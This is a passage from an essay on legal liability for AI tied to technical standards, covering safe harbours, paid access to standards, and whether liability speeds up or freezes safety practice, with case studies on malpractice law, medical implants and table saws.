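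Heidt also expects liability to distort standards. A committee that fears lawsuits will concentrate on injuries whose victims can easily sue and neglect harms spread thinly over many people, such as a shortage of blood. It may also hesitate to improve a standard, because plaintiffs could treat the new edition as an admission that the old one was inadequate. These predictions are plausible, but NSPI's history only partly supports them. NSPI emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 under a new name and set up a separate organisation to write standards.

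The facts of *Meneely* also weaken the case for immunity. NSPI had commissioned a study that found people were hitting the bottom of pools that met its standard, but it kept the standard. Heidt replies that such injuries were always foreseeable and that no pool can be perfectly safe. Even so, a careful standards body would respond to that finding, if only to explain why it was keeping the standard. Under the bad-faith test, NSPI might have escaped liability by showing that it had followed ANSI's procedures and considered the alternatives.

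Heidt admits that standards bodies have no government oversight, do not answer to voters, and often lobby for the industries they write standards for. He suggests the bad-faith test partly for that reason. The test is a reasonable compromise as long as the injured person can still sue the manufacturer. Heidt relies on that condition too, noting that under *The T.J. Hooper* a manufacturer cannot escape liability by following the industry's standard.

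A safe harbour for AI could leave no one liable for an inadequate standard. Suppose a state gave developers a complete defence for following a named standard, and its courts also protected the body that wrote it. If the standard omitted an obvious test and someone died as a result, the developer would be protected because it had complied, and the standards body because it had only given advice. A legislature that offers such a defence should therefore let plaintiffs defeat it by proving that the standard was inadequate, as the Texas product liability statute does, at least in its wording.

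### Paying to read the rules

NIST publishes its AI framework for free, while ISO sells ISO/IEC 42001. Standards bodies say they need the income, and without it they may depend more on the companies whose conduct they are meant to improve. But people who can't read a standard can't criticise it, so a paid standard may reach court after much less outside scrutiny than a free one.

The price of a standard is a poor excuse for a developer that spends millions on training models. It is a better argument for a volunteer who releases a small open model, particularly if the plaintiff claims that everyone in the field knew what the standard recommended.

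Paid access is hardest to defend when a standard becomes law. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, posted hundreds of standards that federal regulations had incorporated by reference, and ASTM, NFPA and another standards body sued it for copyright infringement. In *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that posting these standards free of charge for non-commercial purposes was fair use. The standards bodies kept their copyright, and they had little evidence that years of free posting had reduced their sales.

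If a regulation required developers to follow ISO/IEC 42001, a non-profit could use this ruling to defend publishing it. The ruling doesn't help with a standard that remains voluntary. It is less clear whether it would help if a statute merely offered the standard as one way to qualify for a defence, as Ohio's cybersecurity law does with the ISO/IEC 27000 family.

European courts have gone further with harmonised standards. *James Elliott Construction v. Irish Asphalt* (2016) began when floors and walls cracked in a new Dublin youth centre because the crushed stone beneath it contained pyrite, a mineral that can make stone swell. A harmonised standard covered the stone. The EU's Court of Justice held that the standard was part of EU law even though a private body had written it, so the Court could interpret it. But it held that an Irish court deciding a contract claim did not have to presume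 that stone meeting the standard was fit for use. By the same reasoning, the presumption in Article 40 of the AI Act should not decide a claim for compensation.

Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group asked the European Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused, citing copyright. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled against the Commission because people have an overriding interest in reading the law that applies to them. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard for AI in the Official Journal, a person injured by an AI system should be able to get the text without buying it. They could then check whether the standard required any test for the danger that caused the injury.

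## Whether liability tied to standards speeds up or freezes safety practice

Even a carefully written technical standard can be out of date by the time someone gets hurt. How much that matters depends on what legal protection companies get for following it. Supporters of tying liability to standards expect good precautions to spread faster, while critics expect companies to do only what the standards require. The evidence partly supports both sides, because they tend to have different companies and legal rules in mind.

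### How standards could speed up safety practice

The argument for acceleration has four premises.

1. Some companies leave out precautions that others already know are worth taking, through ignorance or to save money.
2. A technical standard describes those precautions, so any company can adopt them without repeating the research.
3. A written requirement makes an omission easy to prove, so leaving the precaution out becomes more expensive.
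4. Insurers and business customers can insist on compliance in their contracts, which puts pressure on companies that nobody has sued.

Companies do neglect known precautions, as the unfixed software flaws in California's review of data breaches showed. Whether a standard makes that neglect easier to prove depends more on its wording. A plaintiff can easily show that a cable had too few clips, but will find it much harder to show that a red team was not "adequately resourced". The main AI documents therefore do less to expose careless developers than most product standards do.

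Kierans and colleagues rely on nuclear security research that drew on judges, attorneys and insurers, and that found thorough records of good governance can reduce an operator's exposure to liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. Kierans and colleagues also argue that strict documentation rules for aircraft software helped innovation by making liability more predictable, though they offer no measurements. Insurers have covered American nuclear plants since the 1950s but have very few past AI claims to learn from. An insurer might demand an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a developer simply because a certificate is easy to check.

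### How they could freeze it

The argument for freezing also has four premises.

1. The law protects companies that reach a fixed level of care.
2. Doing more costs money and earns little or no extra protection.
3. A court may treat an unfamiliar precaution as a departure from accepted practice, so a company that tries one takes a legal risk.
4. Committees revise their texts more slowly than the technology changes, so the protected level falls further behind.

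In most American negligence cases, complying with a standard is only evidence of reasonable care, so a company can't safely stop there. Compliance does protect a company under Ohio's cybersecurity defence, and it may nearly do so under the Texas presumption for products since *Milburn*. Even with that protection, a company may do more than the law rewards because it fears losing customers or attracting a regulator.

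Slow revision is a more serious problem for AI than for wiring. Hurwitz and Lu suggest, as an intuition, that technical standards usually become important in law late in a technology's development, after safety problems have appeared. AI standards have come much earlier, so a committee may choose the wrong tests, and legal protection would then give developers a reason to keep running them.

### Whether tort law penalises new precautions

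In the best-known argument about unfamiliar precautions, Gideon Parchomovsky and Alex Stein (2008) contend in *Torts and Innovation* that courts' reliance on custom "taxes innovators and subsidizes replicators of conventional technologies". In their main example, a doctor invents a new way to stabilise the heads of people with back injuries from car accidents. It permanently damages the spines of 2 per cent of patients, compared with 5 per cent for the customary method, which costs the same.

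Suppose each method treats 1,000 patients and each injury costs $1 million. The customary method injures fifty people, but the doctors pay nothing because they followed custom. Jane's method injures twenty, and if all twenty win in court, the doctors who used it pay $20 million. Parchomovsky and Stein accept that many innovations survive this liability, especially large improvements. They expect inventors to prefer small changes to conventional methods and to leave some promising inventions unsold.

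They propose two remedies. Courts could "equalize down" by ending custom's special status and comparing costs and benefits, or "equalize up" by giving innovations the same status as custom.

Their account of the law fits medicine better than other fields. They write that courts presume negligence when a defendant departs from a safety custom, but section 13 of the Restatement (Third) treats a departure only as evidence of negligence. An engineer in Jane's position could show the jury that the new method was safer. The newer definition of care for doctors also leaves more room for this argument than the old custom rule did.

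Mark Geistfeld (2015), in a review for the legal site Jotwell, replied that the law can already excuse some departures from customary treatment. If a patient's condition is unusual, the customary treatment doesn't properly apply, and the doctor should be able to avoid liability by showing why. This would help a doctor who adapts a treatment for one patient, but not Jane, whose method is better for ordinary patients too.

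Henderson (2016), in *Tort vs. Technology*, defends American law more broadly. Negligence law judges defendants by what people could have known at the time, so innovators can avoid ruinous liability for dangers nobody could have discovered. Courts also generally refuse to declare a whole category of product defective. Henderson describes how the rules work but does not measure their effects. He also concedes that negligence law is uncertain enough in practice to operate partly like strict liability. This supports Parchomovsky and Stein's argument, because innovators have to worry about how juries will actually behave.

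Some evidence suggests that judges are wary of novelty. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) cites a 1999 experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi in which judges preferred older products with familiar hazards to new ones with uncertain risks, even when the new ones were safer on average.

Unlike Jane, who can't treat the same patient by both methods, an AI developer can run a new test alongside the accepted one. Running both protects the developer from the accusation that it skipped a recognised precaution, but it also has to pay for both, which is a smaller version of the tax that Parchomovsky and Stein describe.

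### Two tests under three legal rules

Suppose a technical standard lists a test that costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million accident from 4 per cent to 2 per cent. A newer test, which the standards committee has not yet considered, costs $3 million and cuts the chance to 1 per cent. A developer can run either test or neither.

Without a test, the expected harm is 4 per cent of $500 million, or $20 million. The listed test reduces it to $10 million and the newer one to $5 million. The newer test prevents another $5 million of expected harm for an extra $1 million, so skipping it would be negligent under the Hand formula.

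The developer's own choice depends on what it expects to pay. Assume that it knows these figures, cares only about its average costs, and can pay any judgment in full. Assume also that victims always sue, that a developer held liable pays the whole $500 million, and that one that ran neither test always loses. Let *s* be the chance that a court holds the developer liable after an accident if it ran the listed test, and *n* the chance if it ran the newer one. In millions of dollars, the listed test then costs the developer 2 + 10*s*, and the newer one costs 3 + 5*n*. It will choose the newer test when

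10*s* − 5*n* > 1.

The table uses an illustrative 10% chance that a jury wrongly blames a developer that ran the newer test. The values of *s* are also illustrative.

| Legal rule | Chance of liability after the listed test (*s*) | Developer's expected cost, listed test | Developer's expected cost, newer test | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence | 80% | $10 million | $3.5 million | Newer |
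| Rebuttable presumption that 30% of plaintiffs overcome | 30% | $5 million | $3.5 million | Newer |
| Rebuttable presumption that 5% of plaintiffs overcome | 5% | $2.5 million | $3.5 million | Listed |
| Complete safe harbour for the listed test | 0% | $2 million | $3.5 million | Listed |

Under the complete safe harbour, the developer saves $1.5 million and the expected harm doubles to $10 million. Extending the protection to the newer test would not change the developer's choice, because that test would still cost $1 million more. Under a rebuttable presumption, the developer switches to the newer test only if plaintiffs have more than a 15 per cent chance of overcoming the presumption, so the result depends more on how courts treat rebuttal evidence than on what the rule is called.

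The loss grows until the committee updates the standard. If the developer releases two models a year and the committee takes three years to add the newer test, six models will be released using the weaker test. Expected harm would rise by $30 million, while the developer would save $6 million on testing.

The result can reverse for a company that could not pay for the accident. A start-up worth $60 million can lose no more than that, so if it runs neither test, its expected liability is 4 per cent of $60 million, or $2.4 million. Under ordinary negligence, the listed test would cost it $2.96 million in total and the newer one $3.06 million, so it runs neither. Under the safe harbour, the listed test costs $2 million and removes all liability, so the start-up runs it. The safe harbour could therefore make a poor developer safer even if it discourages a rich one from improving. Requiring the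 start-up to insure against the full loss might work even better, provided the insurer charged less for better testing.

### What doctors did when the legal standard of care changed

Changes in American malpractice law provide something close to an experiment on whether professionals follow a change in the standard of care. Many states once judged doctors by local custom. Between 1980 and 1999, thirteen states and the District of Columbia switched to a national standard. If doctors respond to liability rules, treatment in those places should have moved towards the national average.

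Frakes (2013), in *The Impact of Medical Liability Standards on Regional Variations in Physician Behavior*, compared the use of various treatments and diagnostic procedures before and after states adopted a national standard of care. After a state adopted it, the gap between its rates and the national ones shrank by 30 to 50 per cent. Frakes and colleagues (2015), in *Do Physicians Respond to Liability Standards?*, found a similar shift in county surgery rates, with larger effects in rural counties.

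This is good evidence that a legal benchmark can spread a practice, but a national rule could spread unnecessary surgery as well as useful screening. Geistfeld interprets the results as doctors responding to the new legal test, not to a new judgment about what was best for patients.

In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena (2014) used hospital records from 1979 to 2005 to study quality directly. They examined caps on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what a careless doctor might have to pay without changing the standard of care, and the switch to national rules, which did change the standard. They compared states that made each change with states that did not, and separated states that began with worse care than average from those that began with better care.

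| Measure (a fall means better care) | After a cap on damages | After a national rule, states that began worse than average | After a national rule, states that began better than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital deaths from selected conditions | +0.8% | −7.6% | +5.2% |
| Avoidable hospital admissions | +0.3% | −47.4% | −1.4% |
| Injuries to mothers in childbirth | −2.2% | −12.6% | −4.3% |
| Preventable complications of delivery | −1.2% | −40.3% | +11% |

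The caps had no statistically significant effect on any of these measures. Frakes and Jena think this is because malpractice law mostly required doctors to do what they were already doing, so weakening it changed little. The national rules had much larger effects where care had been poor. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. With more controls, for example, the estimated fall in avoidable admissions shrinks from 47.4 to 22.3 per cent.

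States with unusually bad results often improve even without a change in the law, which could make the law's effect look larger than it was. Frakes and Jena checked for this and found no sign that the improvement had begun before the rules changed.

The last column addresses the concern that people will do only enough to protect themselves from liability. In states with better care, a national rule arguably let doctors do less than before, yet most measures improved or barely worsened. Complications of delivery did rise by 11 per cent. Deaths also rose, but mostly before the law changed. Frakes and Jena suggest that doctors may have used the new rule as information about good practice and kept useful habits they had learned.

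The finding about poor performers probably carries over to AI better than the one about good performers. A developer that has never tested for a danger could learn from a clear benchmark much as a rural doctor could. But a developer that cuts testing saves money and can release its model sooner, whereas a doctor paid for each treatment may lose money by doing less. Doctors could also see what their colleagues elsewhere did, and AI companies reveal much less about their tests. These studies show that people respond to a legal benchmark, but none involved a committee's written standard, so they can't show how quickly a committee would update one.

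### Liability and new medical devices

The clearest evidence that liability can suppress innovation comes from medical implants. In *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, Galasso and Luo (2019) studied what happened after Vitek, the leading manufacturer of a jaw implant, went bankrupt in 1990. Patients could no longer collect from Vitek, so many sued DuPont, which had supplied one of the materials. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants soon added to suppliers' fears. Large chemical companies earned little from implants compared with their other markets, and several stopped supplying implant manufacturers.

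Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices, using applications from 1985 to 1995. They excluded jaw and breast implants so lawsuits over those products would not distort the result. After 1990, implant patenting fell by 36 per cent relative to patenting of other devices. It also fell relative to patenting by foreign companies, which could more easily buy materials from suppliers outside the United States. Galasso and Luo estimated the cost of the missing devices at $4.1 billion a year or more, without subtracting any benefit from injuries avoided.

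In 1998 Congress protected suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant. Implant patenting gradually recovered four or five years later. This is only suggestive evidence that the law worked, because Galasso and Luo did not try to measure its effect precisely.

The study does not support the claim that more liability always reduces innovation. Galasso and Luo list Parchomovsky and Stein among the scholars who hold that view and argue that the scarce evidence mostly contradicts it. Liability raises the cost of new products, but it also makes safer ones more valuable. A 1993 study of large American companies found that those with higher liability insurance costs spent more on research. Galasso and Luo had earlier found that medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability.

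A 2024 study followed forty-five leading device manufacturers from 1995 to 2020. While a company was fighting a major set of lawsuits over one type of device, it was about 40 per cent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that type. The lawsuits lasted about seven years on average. Applications recovered soon afterwards, and the companies' patenting did not slow down. The devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer than earlier ones.

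The implant study suggests that a large AI developer might refuse to sell its model to small medical companies if they brought in little revenue but a large risk of lawsuits. Galasso and Luo name AI as a field where this could happen. The comparison is limited because DuPont sold a general-purpose material, while an AI developer shapes much of what its customer's product will do. Congress also protected suppliers because of their limited role, not because they had met a technical standard. A similar law for AI would make sense for a company that rents out computing power, but much less sense for one that trained the model.

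The seven-year average complicates both the argument that liability speeds up safety practice and the argument that it freezes it. An AI company that delayed new models for seven years would probably go out of business, so it has a stronger reason to settle early. If it goes to trial instead, the verdict will concern a model it may have replaced ten times, and any lesson about testing will come too late for most of the models released in between.

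### Table saws

Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, invented a safer table saw in 1999. The saw sends a weak electrical signal through its blade. A finger changes the signal much more than dry wood does, and the change releases a spring that drives an aluminium brake into the teeth. The blade stops in about five thousandths of a second, so the user usually gets only a small cut.

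Gass offered to license the invention, SawStop, to the big manufacturers. They objected to its cost, the royalties and the risk that damp wood would set it off. Gass and his partners began selling their own saws in 2004. Their company later alleged in an antitrust suit that the manufacturers had agreed to reject the technology so that no company's adoption of it would expose the others to liability. A federal appeals court revived part of the suit in 2015, but the company lost because it had sued too late.

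The UL standard for table saws required a blade guard, which many users removed because it got in the way. In the 2000s UL added a better guard and a riving knife, a plate behind the blade that helps keep the wood from jamming and flying back at the user, but still did not require saws to detect flesh. Henderson would call the improved guard a "sustaining" innovation, one that makes an existing technology a little better, and Parchomovsky and Stein predict that custom will favour such changes.

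In April 2005 Carlos Osorio badly injured his hand while cutting flooring on a small Ryobi saw without its guard. The saw met the UL standard but, like almost every other saw on the market, lacked flesh detection. He sued the manufacturer in Massachusetts for negligence and for breach of an implied warranty, a claim that works there much like strict product liability. Gass testified about the flesh-detection system he had invented. The jury found Osorio partly at fault but awarded him $1.5 million.

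In *Osorio v. One World Technologies* (2011), the manufacturer argued on appeal that the verdict would in effect outlaw cheap, light saws, because the device would make them heavier and more expensive. This argument relied on a version of the rule against condemning a whole category of product. Henderson presents that rule as a protection for innovators, but the company used it to defend the older design. The First Circuit upheld the verdict, holding that jurors could weigh the extra cost and weight against the injuries that the device would prevent.

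One verdict did not change the industry. Later lawsuits had mixed results. An Illinois jury found for Ryobi in a similar case, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because of errors in the first one. Bosch introduced its own flesh-detecting saw, but the US International Trade Commission barred imports of it in 2017 for infringing SawStop's patents.

In 2003 Gass had also petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require a safety system on every table saw. Federal law requires the agency to rely on a voluntary standard if it would adequately reduce the danger and most companies are likely to follow it, so the UL standard could have blocked a federal rule. The agency began the rulemaking in October 2011, the same month as the *Osorio* appeal, and proposed a rule in May 2017 (Federal Register, 2025). Under the proposal, a probe standing in for a finger would move towards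 the spinning blade at one metre a second, and the blade could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into it. At that speed the saw has about three and a half thousandths of a second to react after contact.

The agency published a revised proposal in November 2023. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reports that SawStop offered in February 2024 to share one key remaining patent if the rule passed. In August 2025 the CPSC (2025) announced it would withdraw several proposed rules, including this one. The Federal Trade Commission then also called for ending the proposal. The withdrawal became official on 29 September 2025, twenty-two years after Gass's petition.

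The CPSC defended its decision by arguing that the rule would have required a single patented technology and created a monopoly. The proposed test didn't name a technology, but a performance standard can still favour one company if its patents cover the only practical way to pass. The objection was strong in 2017, when SawStop had just kept Bosch's saw out of the country. It was weaker by 2025, because some patents had expired, SawStop had made its offer, and Altendorf and Felder were selling saws that used cameras or other sensors.

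The injuries continued throughout. The National Consumers League estimates that there are 54,850 blade injuries a year, including 4,000 amputations, at a cost of more than $4 billion (Woodworking Network, *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*). That is about $73,000 an injury. If flesh detection added $300 to the price of a saw, it would be worth the money if it prevented one injury of average cost for every 240 or so saws.

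This history supports critics who fear that safety practice will freeze, but it doesn't show that legal protection caused the freeze. The manufacturers had no safe harbour, and Osorio won even though the saw met the UL standard. They kept selling the older design, probably because patents made the alternative expensive and lawsuits were too rare and unpredictable to outweigh its cost. A safe harbour for saws that met the UL standard would have prevented even Osorio's verdict.

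AI developers can often copy a testing method from a published paper, so patents should obstruct them less than they obstructed table saw makers. Delay is a bigger concern. A table saw from 2003 still works much like a new one, so a safety rule would still have been useful after twenty-two years. But a test for a 2026 model may be useless by 2028, so an agency that moved at the CPSC's pace would finish its rule too late.

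### Keeping a protected standard up to date

A legislature that wants standards to help careless companies catch up could still offer some protection from liability. The simplest way to try to keep that protection from becoming outdated is to give it an expiry date. For example, a law might protect developers for one year if they run a listed test, and extend the protection only if a public body reviews the test and renews it. Inaction would then favour safety, the reverse of what happened with table saws. If the review is late, developers return to ordinary negligence and can still offer the old standard as evidence, so the gap is tolerable. However, developers would lobby for automatic renewal, and a legislature that agreed to it would lose the benefit of the expiry date.

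Ohio law instead refers to the current version of each framework. This avoids protecting a company that follows an abandoned text, but the requirements change only when the committee revises them. UL's table saw standard went for years without requiring flesh detection, so a law that protected companies for following the current version would have protected those that left it out. A reference to the current version therefore needs an expiry date, or a way for plaintiffs to prove that the version is inadequate.

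Performance targets leave companies free to invent better methods. Under the CPSC's proposal, a manufacturer could have used a brake, a camera or a new method, as long as the probe was cut no more than slightly. But a target gives a company no reason to do better than the number. AI also has no test that everyone accepts as a stand-in for the real danger, as the probe was. If a target counts how often a model gives dangerous answers to a known set of questions, the developer can train the model on similar questions and pass without making it much safer. Keeping the questions secret and replacing them often would help, and so would lowering the permitted failure rate as the best models improve.

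A defence can also end when the company knows of a danger that the standard doesn't address. Utah's cybersecurity law has such an exception for threats to data. In the example of the two tests, the developer chooses the newer one if victims have more than a 15 per cent chance of proving such knowledge. The exception suits AI because developers usually discover flaws in their models long before a committee does. It has to be limited to specific dangers, since every developer knows that its models have some flaws. It could also discourage developers from looking for flaws. A legislature could reduce this risk by making the defence conditional on monitoring models after release and keeping the results.

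Competing private verifiers, like those in early drafts of California's SB 813, might update their certification tests much faster than a committee. A verifier could adopt the $3 million test as soon as its staff were convinced, without a ballot. But the developer chooses and pays the verifier. If one verifier requires the newer test and another accepts the older one, a developer that wants only the certificate will hire the second and save $1 million.

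The state could withdraw approval from verifiers whose certified models cause more accidents, but serious accidents are too rare for this to work well. If each of one verifier's models had a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident and each of another's had a 1 per cent chance, the state would need records of about 2,300 models from each verifier to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. It would therefore have to judge verifiers on their methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them. Assigning verifiers to developers at random would at least stop developers from choosing the most lenient one.
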